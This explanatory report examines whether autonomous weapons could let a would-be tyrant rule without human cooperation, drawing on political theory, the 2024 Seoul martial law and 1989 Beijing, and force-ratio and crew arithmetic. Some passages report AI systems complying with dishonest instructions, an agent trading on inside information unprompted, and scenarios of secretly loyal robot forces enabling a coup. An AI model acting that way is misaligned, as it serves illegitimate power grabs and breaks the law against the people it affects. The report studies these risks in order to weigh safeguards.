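# Could a tyrant assemble a robot army? Labour, money, secrecy and the safeguards against seizing power with autonomous weapons

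## The question, the terms and the argument

A robot army is a force of armed machines large and capable enough to do the coercive work of soldiers or police. The idea attracts interest because rulers have long needed many people to use force for them, and those people can refuse, desert or change sides. Autonomous weapons might free a would-be tyrant from depending on them. Or the machines might require so many workers, so much money and so much secrecy that the tyrant would still depend on people, though in other ways.

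### Terms

In this report, a tyrant is a person who holds or seeks power over a country that no law, election or rival institution can remove. The term covers a general planning a coup, an elected president who intends never to leave office, and a dictator who has ruled for thirty years. Cooperation is the work or obedience that a tyrant needs from others, whether or not they give it willingly. Wages, lies and threats can all secure it, and a technician who works on a machine without knowing its purpose is still cooperating. Defection is the withdrawal of cooperation, when soldiers, police or officials refuse an order or join the other side.

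The word "autonomous" covers two abilities, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Lethal autonomy is a weapon's ability to select and attack a target without a human deciding on that attack. Operational autonomy is a force's ability to fuel, arm, repair, move and direct itself without human workers. A small attack drone that searches an area, recognises a vehicle and dives on it while nobody watches has lethal autonomy. But it has almost no operational autonomy, because a crew has to charge its battery, fit its warhead, drive it to the field, choose the area and launch it. Any member of that crew could refuse. A land mine is the extreme case, because it kills with no human decision at the moment of killing and can do nothing else for itself.

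### The 2013 dispute

In his TEDGlobal talk *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot*, the novelist Daniel Suarez (2013) argued that lethal autonomy endangers democracy because it lets a very small number of people wage war. According to Amara's transcript of the talk, he thought the technology was close. He showed two automatic sniper stations in the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Both could identify a human target and fire on it, one of them at more than a kilometre. A person still approved each shot, but Suarez stressed that this was a choice, not a technical requirement.

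Suarez's main argument was historical. Around 1400 the best weapons were expensive to build and maintain, so a small elite could use them to dominate everyone else, and political power was concentrated at the top of society. Gunpowder and cannon then made armour and castles obsolete, and the number of fighters began to matter more than their quality. Rulers who depended on more of their people had to share power with them, and representative government developed as a result. On this account, weapons that need hardly any people could undo five centuries of movement towards democracy. Suarez told this history in under a minute and offered no evidence for the causal link beyond the order of events, so it is better read as a hypothesis than a finding.

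Suarez also gave three reasons why militaries that own remotely piloted drones would drift towards lethal autonomy. Drones produce more video than people can watch (by his figures, the American fleet's output rose from 71 hours in 2004 to 300,000 in 2011). Jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot, which favours drones that can finish a mission alone. And an attack by an unmarked, copied machine is hard to trace, which suits anyone who wants to deny responsibility. These reasons all concern the decision to fire. A drone that can operate without a radio link still needs somebody to load it, and Suarez doesn't account for that work when he moves from the claim that no human decides on the attack to the claim that very few people are needed for war.

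Suarez also said in the talk that phone locations, messages and payments reveal who knows whom, and that software can pick out the organisers and opinion-makers at the centre of a social network. A repressive government could kill those few people and leave the rest of a movement without cohesion. If that is right, some kinds of repression need far fewer machines than garrisoning every street would. Suarez proposed an international treaty banning autonomous weapons, a cryptographically signed identity built into every robot at the factory, and public tracking of drones.

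That summer the talk prompted a long thread on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The opening post added a point Suarez had left out, that drones, unlike human soldiers, cannot mutiny. *Near-Term Risk* called it unthinkable that American soldiers would decide one evening to follow a leader bent on total power, but quite conceivable that the same leader could launch the attack with combat drones. The post also suggested that machines might be quicker and cheaper to multiply than soldiers, who take eighteen years to grow up and then draw salaries and benefits.

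Several of the sceptical replies were about labour. One participant wrote that a machine force still needs logistics, maintenance and programming, so a tyrant would need help from fewer people, but still from many. This participant guessed that drones might raise the chance of such a takeover from 0.1% to 0.3%, which still left it behind other disasters. Others said that a private army of this kind would cost more than anyone could pay and involve too many people to stay hidden. Participants also guessed at numbers for several of these points, and most said they were guessing. Their figures included a headcount of about one person in 200, a wage bill in the trillions of dollars and a 5% chance that any given election puts the wrong person in charge of the machines.

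*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems better than top human experts could replace not only soldiers but also officials and workers, so a coup would need hardly any human supporters. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (February 2026), Amodei, who heads the AI company, asks who could "say no" if one person or a small group coordinated 10 million drones.

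### Four ways to end up with a robot army

Participants in the 2013 thread talked past each other for some time because they had different tyrants in mind. One sceptic eventually distinguished four scenarios.

A major power may convert its armed forces to machines for ordinary military reasons, and someone inside the state may then turn them on the country. That person might be an officer staging a coup, an illegal seizure of government by a small group using force or the threat of it. Or it might be a lawful leader who uses the machines to remove the limits on their office, which is an executive takeover. The sceptic doubted both, arguing that the United States has long-standing procedures for controlling its most dangerous weapons, and that a president with a small cabal would find nuclear weapons easier to use than robots. A good reply elsewhere in the thread was that a nuclear weapon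 can only destroy its target, whereas armed robots can hold checkpoints and roads and control particular people, which ruling a country requires.

A foreign state may defeat its rivals with unmanned forces. The sceptic thought the robots would hardly matter in this case, because a state able to out-develop and then defeat the United States could presumably do so without them. They would make the difference between winning and losing only for a country with an enormous economy and a small population, and the sceptic knew of no aggressive dictatorship of that kind.

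Much of the thread was about the supervillain version, in which a private person builds an army and overthrows a government with it.

Finally, an existing dictator may use machines to stay in power. The sceptic argued in 2013 that dictatorships lagged too far behind in technology for this to matter soon, that only Iran, Russia and China were likely to develop such weapons while still undemocratic, and that even there robots could not guarantee a dictator's safety. This argument depended on the state of industry at the time and looks weaker now. Amodei, who counts China and Russia among America's "autocratic adversaries", told CBS News that adversaries may at some point have fully autonomous weapons, and gave this as a reason democracies might come to need them too.

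The objections about recruitment, cost and secrecy apply mainly to a private builder, who has to find thousands of workers for an illegal project, pay them without a tax base, and hide factories and test sites from a government with satellites and police. A defence ministry, by contrast, advertises for engineers, gets its money from the legislature, and can keep its designs secret without hiding that the programme exists. The sceptic conceded that close to 100% of an arbitrary sample of people would work on military robots for their own state. A dictator in office also has a treasury and a workforce, and does not need to conceal that the regime is arming itself.

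In a major power, most of the cooperation comes before there is any tyrant to refuse. Engineers and factory workers build the force in good faith for national defence, and their work is finished by the time somebody misuses it. Only people whose work continues could still defect, such as the crews that launch, supply and repair the machines, and the officers and technicians who pass on their orders. The remaining protection depends on how many of these people are still needed to operate the force when somebody tries to misuse it.

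### The argument in steps

The case for alarm has five premises. The replies come mostly from the sceptics of 2013, though some of their doubts have since become sharper.

1. Holding a country by force takes many people. Sceptics agree, and want a longer count. People who build, move, fuel and mend weapons contribute to the use of force along with those who pull triggers, and a ruler needs them too.

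2. Those people can refuse, and the risk of refusal restrains rulers. One reply was that the restraint is weaker than it looks, because ordinary people have often taken part in atrocities when told to. Another participant doubted that it was tested much, since the orders soldiers would refuse are mostly orders that the present command has no wish to give. A third pointed out that soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, such as torture and rape, while a drone does not act out of boredom or hatred and can keep a permanent log of its instructions. These replies lower the value of the safeguard that machines would remove. They do not show that it is worthless, and the remark about present commanders says nothing about future ones.

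3. Machines do not refuse. The sceptics' reply rests on operational autonomy: the drone will not mutiny, but its crew may. How long that reply holds depends on technology. One participant expected the US Air Force to take humans out of decisions about a single aircraft's flights around 2045, out of a whole squadron, including its maintenance and command, around 2065, and out of anything larger never. Forethought accepts the condition behind the reply, since its scenarios require AI far beyond that of 2025 and robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. But it cites many researchers and industry leaders who find such AI plausible within five or ten years. It also expects pressure to make military systems follow the law and not only their leaders' instructions. In one of its scenarios, though, designers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without settling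 which comes first, and the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

4. A tyrant could obtain enough machines. Here the sceptics brought in the headcount, the wage bill and the difficulty of hiding a large arms programme. Against a private builder these are serious obstacles. Against a government they lose most of their force, and the thread's more worried members came to rest their case on an army that a country builds lawfully and one person later controls. "Enough" is also uncertain. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a seizure of power might need only a fraction of a country's machines. Keeping a hostile population under control afterwards is a larger task.

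5. No institution would stop it. The sceptics pointed to existing controls on weapons, to the fact that a president does not personally direct every unit, and to the poor record of conspiracies that have to last for decades. The worried side answered that institutions depend on force in the end. A supreme court can rule against a president, but if the president's machines can defeat everyone who might carry out the ruling, nobody can make it stick.

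If all five premises hold, a tyrant could seize or keep a country with the cooperation of very few people. A sceptic can defeat the argument in a given scenario by refuting one premise. But the argument succeeds if all five hold together in any one scenario, so refuting it for a private army does not refute it for an automated state.

A participant in the thread listed ways for a tyrant to get the necessary help: preying on a country in turmoil, telling the crews that they serve a good cause, or starting with a few armed machines and using them to coerce more operators, who can then coerce others. A sceptic asked why these methods should not work just as well with rifles. If they could recruit enough people to run a robot army, they could recruit an ordinary one, and yet free societies with plenty of rifles exist. The answer was that the methods may be the same while the numbers differ. If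 each helper can subdue many more people with machines than with a rifle, a scheme that would once have failed for lack of helpers might now have enough. The dispute therefore depends on the ratio between the people a force needs and the people it can control. The same participant asked for that ratio, both for current weapons and for those of eras when oppression was common, but the person asked had no idea what it was.

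## Why rulers need soldiers who can refuse

The ratio of helpers to subjects matters only if helpers can refuse to help, and if rulers lose power when helpers refuse. Political theorists believed both claims long before anyone tested them by counting cases. In 1969 Hannah Arendt wrote that only the development of robot soldiers could make them false.

### Obedience as the basis of rule

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could dominate a million others. He answered that the million lend him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them, so he falls as soon as they stop serving. He suggested that they keep serving because each layer of the hierarchy gains enough from the one above to hold down the one below. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his profits. They control six hundred,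 who in turn control six thousand, who receive offices and provinces. The figures are only illustrative, but a robot army would change the structure they describe, because machines could replace the lower layers and leave the tyrant with the five or six.

David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that governors have nothing to support them but opinion, because the governed always outnumber them and so have force on their side. He thought this was true even of despots. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guard like men, by their opinion. On this view, a ruler always needs the consent of those who carry the weapons, even if he can do without most other people's.

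In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence, which earlier writers had conflated. She used "power" for what comes from people acting together, which always requires numbers, and "violence" for what relies on instruments and can, up to a point, manage without numbers. She observed that governments have always been so much better armed than their subjects that improvements in weapons hardly change the odds, yet revolutions still succeed. She argued that a government's superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey and are prepared to use their weapons. Once they stop, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian Revolution. Even slave-owners, whose slaves outnumbered them, depended on organised solidarity with other owners.

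Arendt then made an exception for robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. The passage reappears with small changes in her book *On Violence*, and the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces the book's wording. She had not worked out this forecast carefully. Elsewhere in the original essay she repeated a claim that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was wrong by at least half a century.

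Arendt's own argument also limits this exception, because she thought that violence can destroy power but never create it. A conqueror looks at once for local collaborators because ruling by force alone is so difficult. A regime of pure terror eventually breaks up every organised group, including its own supporters, and Arendt believed that Stalin's officials relaxed the terror because they feared it would paralyse the whole country. A tyrant with robot soldiers could therefore kill anyone and still need people to run the railways and bring in the harvest. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, gave the example of Ghana in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers who had seized power there eventually handed it back because dissatisfaction was so widespread that other parts of society would not cooperate. The AI in Forethought's scenarios could replace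 those other parts too, but that would take far more than autonomous weapons.

### Paying supporters and convincing soldiers

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors developed from the 1990s, turns La Boétie's layers into a model. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some say in who leads. The winning coalition, of size W, is the group of supporters the leader cannot do without. If the leader spends an amount R on private rewards, each coalition member receives R/W, so members of a small coalition can become very rich. A member who deserts to a challenger may be left out of the new coalition, because the challenger also needs only W supporters out of S. The deserter's chance of a place is roughly W/S. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of a million, that chance is one in a thousand, and hardly anyone would give up a fortune on those odds.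 Where W is about half of S, as in a simple majority election, the chance is about even and loyalty is weaker.

Heather Roff, a political scientist, applied the theory to weapons in 2016 on the blog Duck of Minerva. Repressive rulers have always had to reward the people who carry out the repression and worry that they might become dissatisfied. Roff argued that a ruler with autonomous weapons would need to do neither, and could intimidate the remaining members of the coalition instead of buying their support. She expected the weapons to spread through open sales and the black market, so a regime could acquire them even if it couldn't invent them, and she imagined connecting them to software that tracks people's faces, movements and social media.

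Roff considered the objection that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose staff want something in return. She accepted that this had been true of every regime so far, but thought it might stop being true once rulers no longer relied on "fickle" humans for violence. She answered the objection that a terrorised population would eventually rise up by saying only that it may or may not. Roff had no case of automated repression to study, so her argument is a deduction from the theory. The theory also gives a reason to doubt it, because coalition members are loyal when the leader can replace them. If only a handful of engineers can keep the machines running, they are very hard to replace and can ask for a great deal.

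A reader commenting on Roff's post described a less futuristic version. Riot-control robots might still need remote human operators, but there could be fewer of them than there are riot police today. The operators would sit unarmed in a few buildings while software recorded what each of them did, and a few armed loyalists could watch over many of them. This arrangement doesn't require a weapon that selects its own targets. Operators could still refuse orders, but refusal would be rarer and easier to punish.

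Payment helps explain why soldiers stay loyal from year to year. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* examines how they behave during a coup. According to Davidson's summary on AXRP, soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath in which they kill civilians and one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. Or they assemble the top commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. Officers who dislike the coup cannot easily find out how many others dislike it, because asking is dangerous. In Davidson's example, a tenth of an army can succeed even though most of the rest would have preferred the old government.

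Suppose an officer gains G by joining a coup that succeeds and loses L by joining one that fails, compared with staying out. If the officer estimates the chance of success as p, joining is the better choice when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the officer has to be more than 80% sure the coup will succeed. Every officer who visibly joins raises p for the others, so officers tend to act together, whether they join or stay out.

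Machines do not have expectations of this kind, and it is not clear who benefits from that. A colonel with one battalion and a microphone could not bluff a fleet of drones that accept orders only from authenticated commanders, but someone who controlled the authenticated commands would not need to bluff. Machines that stay neutral may not be much of a safeguard either. Davidson argued that if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to seize power.

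### How much defection matters

The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It covers 323 major campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims, against 26% of the mainly violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to defection. Soldiers hesitate to shoot at unarmed crowds that may include their neighbours, whereas an armed attack gives them a reason to stay united. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces were much more likely to succeed.

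That association probably overstates the effect of defection. If Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win, some deserted because the regime was already collapsing, so the campaign's success partly caused their desertion. People may also choose nonviolent methods more often against governments that are already weak or reluctant to use force. Chenoweth later reported that only about a third of the nonviolent campaigns of the 2010s had succeeded, so the 53% success rate does not hold for every period. Individual cases are more helpful here because they show who received which order and what happened next.

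### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's brief martial law is a useful case because the man who gave the orders was the lawful head of state, and several courts have since examined what he did. President Yoon Suk Yeol was in conflict with an opposition that controlled the National Assembly and had cut his budget. On the evening he declared martial law, he told six ministers of his plan. According to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*, he then summoned six more to make up the quorum for a cabinet meeting, and began the meeting when four of them had arrived. He did not notify the other seven.

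Yoon announced martial law on air at 10:28 p.m. A chronology on I·CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, gives the next steps. Lawmakers and citizens started to gather at the assembly. About 1,900 police officers blocked the way in, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. At 11:25 p.m. the army chief, Park An-su, became martial law commander, and the first decree followed immediately. More than 200 soldiers entered the assembly around midnight.

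Soldiers broke windows to get into the main building, and assembly staff piled furniture in their way. Commanders later testified that Yoon had told them to have the lawmakers dragged out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he was ordered to bring them out, and that he told a unit on its way to the assembly to stop and wait at a bridge. At about 1 a.m., the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution obliges a president to comply when a majority of all members demands this. The soldiers began to withdraw, and the cabinet lifted the decree at about 4:30 a.m.

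*South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) credits the citizens who came out, the lawmakers who scaled the walls, the agreement across party lines and the "hesitant, lukewarm response from the troops". The Constitutional Court also mentioned the passive conduct of soldiers and police in its ruling on Yoon's removal. No unit mutinied or changed sides. The soldiers went more or less where their officers sent them, but they did the work slowly and incompletely for two and a half hours, which was enough delay.

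The legal consequences took much longer. A first impeachment bill failed because the governing party boycotted the vote, and a second passed on 14 December with 204 votes, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. In January 2025 Yoon used his bodyguards and the police to keep investigators away from his residence, but they arrested him later that month. The Constitutional Court removed him in April by eight votes to none, according to I·CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. The judges said that sending soldiers to the assembly was the core of the case, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). The former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, received 30 years.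 Both Yoon and the prosecutors appealed. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the appeal verdict is due on 26 January 2027 and that the prosecutors again want the death penalty.

In a separate case about the cabinet meeting and the resistance to arrest, the Seoul High Court found that officials have no duty to follow unlawful instructions. The Supreme Court upheld the seven-year sentence in July 2026, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Under South Korean law, officials are thus expected to do roughly what the soldiers at the assembly did.

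Suppose Yoon had been able to send machines. The first part of the evening would have gone the same way, since none of the ministers at the cabinet meeting prevented the declaration. The cordon might have been very different. About 1,900 officers failed to keep 190 lawmakers out, partly because a police officer who sees an elderly politician climbing a wall has to decide whether to pull them down. With armed machines and sensors along the perimeter, no officer would have had to make that decision. Keeping out only 40 of the 190 would have left the assembly one vote short of a majority of its members.

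An attack drone can kill a lawmaker but cannot carry one out of a room. Yoon's lawyers maintain that he never intended to hurt anybody. If that is true, attack drones would have been of little use to him except as a threat. To clear the chamber without a massacre, he would have needed machines that can restrain and remove people, which are much harder to build than attack drones. Any machines would also have had to reach the assembly, and if crews had to load them onto trucks, an officer like Cho could have made the trucks wait at the bridge.

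Using machines instead of soldiers might have made the largest difference after 1 a.m. The vote gave every soldier in the building a lawful reason to leave and showed them that the president was losing. In Singh's terms, it changed what they expected of one another. A machine would have stopped because of the vote only if its designers had built it to do so. Yoon could have left the machines in place while he considered what to do, and nobody there could have persuaded them to leave.

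Prosecutors accused Yoon of secretly sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). His lawyers had said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that North Korea had floated across the border, as Arab News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* reported. Whichever account is right, the people who prepared and launched the drones did not stop the operation. People can refuse an order only when they can see what it is for, and a secret flight over an enemy capital looks like an ordinary military order, unlike dragging members of parliament out of their seats.

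### Beijing, June 1989

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of demonstrations in and around Tiananmen Square. When the first army columns approached, residents surrounded the trucks and argued with the soldiers, and after a few days the troops pulled back to the outskirts. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. His superiors removed him, and a court-martial later sentenced him to five years in prison.

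On the night of 3 June the army returned with armoured vehicles and live ammunition, and soldiers from Xu's 38th were among those who shot their way in from the west. The government said a few hundred people died, including soldiers. Other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand.

Chinese soldiers could refuse, and at least one very senior officer did, but the massacre happened anyway. One difference from Seoul was that the Chinese leadership had two weeks to replace reluctant commanders and bring in units from distant provinces, whereas Yoon had a couple of hours. The leaders who won the internal argument were also willing to kill large numbers of people, and no assembly met to give the soldiers a lawful way out. An officer who hesitated on 3 June had every reason to think the next unit would obey.

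The two cases suggest that soldiers' reluctance mostly causes delay. The legislature in Seoul used the delay to vote, while the government in Beijing used it to find more obedient soldiers. Machines would have removed the delay in both cities, but the loss would have been much greater in Seoul, which had an institution that could act in that time.

### Whether machines obey

All this assumes that a machine does what its commander says. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides good evidence from 13 experiments on a much milder version of this question. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls for money and could lie. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six.

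In the most relevant experiment, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The human agents earned a bonus for following the instructions. Nearly all the agents, human and machine, complied with requests to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents and 93% of the machine agents complied, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a second task, where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models also complied with most requests for full cheating.

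These numbers support the claim that machines refuse less often than people, but the machines did sometimes refuse. With no special warning, GPT-4 failed to carry out about four in ten of the fully dishonest requests in the tax game. Köbis and colleagues then tested three warnings: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the developer's background instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message. The flat prohibition in the user's message worked best, but a tyrant would be the user and could leave it out. A safeguard would have to be built into the machine where the person giving orders cannot change it. Whether AI developers can train models to refuse to help seize power is a question about command of the machines.

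The experiments were very different from a battlefield. The stakes were a few cents, the dishonest act hurt nobody physically, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The human agents were volunteers who lost a small bonus if they refused. A soldier who refuses may go to prison, as Xu did, and training and comrades also push soldiers to obey. The 42% is therefore not an estimate of how many soldiers would fire on a crowd. But the explanation Köbis and colleagues propose for the gap still applies to soldiers. They suggest that a person bears a moral burden for doing wrong on someone else's behalf and a machine does not.

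They also studied the people who give the orders. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 75% were. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. The dial let them get a dishonest result without describing it. Similarly, a ruler could tell a machine to restore order by morning without saying that anyone should die. Vague orders work on human subordinates too, but a human has to work out what the order means in practice, and may then refuse.

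A machine that doesn't refuse orders may also be unreliable. Köbis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI agent under pressure to make money traded on inside information, although nobody had told it to break the law. A commander wants a force that carries out the order and goes no further. An agent that pursues a goal by means its owner never approved is dangerous to the owner too, so a tyrant who buys machines to escape the risk of mutiny takes on a risk of malfunction instead. Everyone else is worse off as well, because soldiers are most likely to refuse when an order is plainly monstrous, which is when refusal does the most good, while a software fault is unrelated to how wicked the order is. The fault may spare a crowd or kill bystanders, and if every machine runs the same software, it may do so everywhere at once.

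### Two objections

In Seoul, the lawful president of a country that had been a democracy for 37 years gave orders that soldiers were reluctant to carry out, and their reluctance affected the result within hours. This contradicts an objection from the 2013 thread, that commanders have no wish to give orders soldiers would refuse.

A more general problem with the objection is that leaders who know soldiers will refuse certain orders will not give them, so nobody will observe a refusal. Davidson made a related point about the United States, where he described military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues are too. A president who wanted their help in overturning the constitution would expect them to refuse. The absence of such orders could therefore mean that this restraint works well or that every president has been honourable, and it is impossible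 to tell which from the American record. Automation would remove the restraint, so a country would rely entirely on its presidents being honourable, without knowing whether that was what had protected it before.

The other objection was that machines would not commit the crimes that human soldiers commit without orders. This advantage might save many lives in a war between two law-abiding states, but machines would also make other crimes easier to order. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argued that fighting with machines should weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians. He reasoned that war settles disputes by hurting people, and when both sides send machines to the front, the people left to hurt are the ones at home. He was writing mainly about war between states, and his argument was theoretical, because no war has taken place without human combatants.

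By training and supervising its soldiers and putting offenders on trial, an army can reduce the atrocities they commit without orders, and its government usually has some interest in doing so. When the government orders the atrocity, the people who would normally investigate it work for the person responsible. A permanent log of every instruction would help with unordered atrocities, but it would help with ordered ones only after the tyrant had lost, as Yoon had by the time the Constitutional Court heard his defence minister and police chief as witnesses.

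## How many people a robot army needs

The number of people needed to build, launch, supply and repair a robot army depends on how many machines the tyrant wants, which depends on what they are for. Blocking the doors of a parliament for one night takes far fewer machines and people than controlling a hostile country for ten years, and participants in the 2013 thread sometimes switched from discussing one task to the other without noticing.

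### How large the army has to be

Military planners often size an occupying army by its force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, explained that they count inhabitants rather than enemy fighters because most of the force is there to protect and control the population and to cut guerrillas off from anyone who might help them. The force therefore has to grow with the population.

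Quinlivan, a researcher at RAND, collected ratios from past operations and from ordinary policing. The last column below applies each ratio to 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio for 340 million people |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, constabulary formed after October 1945 | 2.2 | 0.7 million |
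| United States, ordinary policing in the early 1990s | 2.3 | 0.8 million |
| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants, early 1990s | 5.7 | 1.9 million |
| Dominican Republic, American intervention of 1965 | 6.6 | 2.2 million |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 6.8 million |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | about 20 | 6.8 million |

Twenty per thousand has since become a rule of thumb. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps counterinsurgency manual, as quoted in an Army article, gives 20 as a common minimum and puts most recommendations between 20 and 25. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* credits the rule to Quinlivan, though he wrote that his cases illustrated the argument without proving it, and that the forces in them did not always succeed. A similar rule had circulated since the Malayan campaign, and according to the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*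 (2016), the British counterinsurgency expert Sir Robert Thompson said that a journalist had invented it.

The figure of 6.8 million is a rough one for a country that resists about as much as Malaya did. Germans in late 1945 had just lost a war, and one constable for every 450 civilians was enough to keep public order and police the black market. Cruelty doesn't reduce the requirement to that level. Indian forces in Punjab carried out hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and Quinlivan observed that their campaign still took a large force, about 115,000 for 20 million people. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty. Adding police at the ratio in the table gives roughly six per thousand residents, so a tyrant whom every American soldier and police officer obeyed would have a force about as large, relative to population, as the one in Punjab.

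The size of the force also depends on the strategy. *Tailored Force Requirements* finds that armies need more troops to protect or coerce a whole population than to go after enemy fighters. The targeted killing of organisers that Suarez feared falls under the second strategy, so it would need a smaller force, provided that the software identified the right people and the killings did not turn many more against the regime.

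A robot army might also need fewer machines than a human army needs soldiers for the same work, because machines don't sleep. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so guarding one post at all times takes 4.2 people, before holidays and illness. If all 6.8 million soldiers and police worked 40-hour weeks, about 1.6 million would be on duty at any moment. Soldiers on campaign work longer hours, and machines spend time charging and under repair, so the real saving would be smaller. An army abroad also has to rest its troops. Quinlivan calculated that soldiers get two years between six-month tours if a fifth of the force is away, but only one year if a third is.

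All this assumes that a machine can do a soldier's work, but most machines cannot do the work of occupation. Quinlivan noted that peace operations relied on infantry because nothing else could make up the bulk of the force. A drone with a camera can replace a sentry, but not the infantry who search houses, question people and make arrests.

A coup needs a much smaller force. Forethought mentions a few battalions, which would be perhaps two or three thousand soldiers, since a battalion has between a few hundred and a thousand. Yoon sent more than 2,000 police and soldiers to a single building and failed. Holding a capital takes more. Quinlivan thought that an intervening army had to bring the capital under visible control quickly or lose its credibility. For Washington, with about 700,000 inhabitants, 20 per thousand comes to 14,000. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's chief executive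 uses tiny drones against key officials and then has thousands of small drones patrol the capital. The number is invented but plausible for that job. The plotters would still have to hope that the rest of the country accepted the result.

### The headcount from 2013

One of the worried participants in the 2013 thread assumed that a robot army would need as many programmers as Microsoft had employees (97,811) and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had (171,700). The total is 269,511 people, or 0.22% of the roughly 120 million Americans fit for military service. The participant then doubled the percentage to allow for maintenance and supply, which gives about 539,000 people, a little under one in 200 of those fit for service.

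A critic replied that 1.5 million people would never volunteer to build an army for a tyrant. The critic had mistakenly taken one in 200 of the whole American population, then a little over 300 million, instead of one in 200 of the 120 million, which nearly tripled the estimate. Another participant objected that 120 million was the wrong denominator because the armed forces had only a few million members, and suggested 5% as a better figure. The first participant answered that 120 million was the largest number of people who could defend the country against the robots. The choice of denominator changes the percentage but not the estimated workforce of 539,000.

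None of these replies mentioned a more serious fault, which is that the estimate does not take into account the number of robots. By this method, an army of a thousand robots would need 539,000 people, and so would an army of ten million. The choice of companies is also arbitrary. Most of Microsoft's staff did work that no robot army needs, and the estimate left out workers at the suppliers that made many of Boeing's parts.

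A usable headcount has to start from the machines. Let N be the number of machines, c the number of people a tyrant must employ to operate and maintain each one, h the hours of labour that go into building one, and L its working life in years. A full-time worker puts in about 1,800 hours a year, so:

people needed = N × (c + h / (1,800 × L))

The crew term, c, caused the longest factual argument in the thread.

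### Crews for large drones

A sceptic claimed that a Predator, an American surveillance and attack drone about the size of a light aircraft, needed more people to run it than a fighter did. The sceptic's side cited figures of about 100 support staff for an F-16 fighter, 168 for a Predator and 180 for its larger successor, the Reaper. A doubter had assumed that a drone would need fewer people because it is smaller and slower than a fighter and has no pilot to keep alive.

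The doubter then found that the two figures covered different amounts of flying time. The 168 people kept a Predator in the air for 24 hours, while the F-16's hundred supported one mission, which can last three or four hours. Per hour of flight, the Predator needed 7 people and the F-16 about 29. This comparison favours the drone, because an F-16's ground crew can send it up more than once a day. With two missions a day, the F-16 needs about 14 people per flight hour, still twice as many as the Predator.

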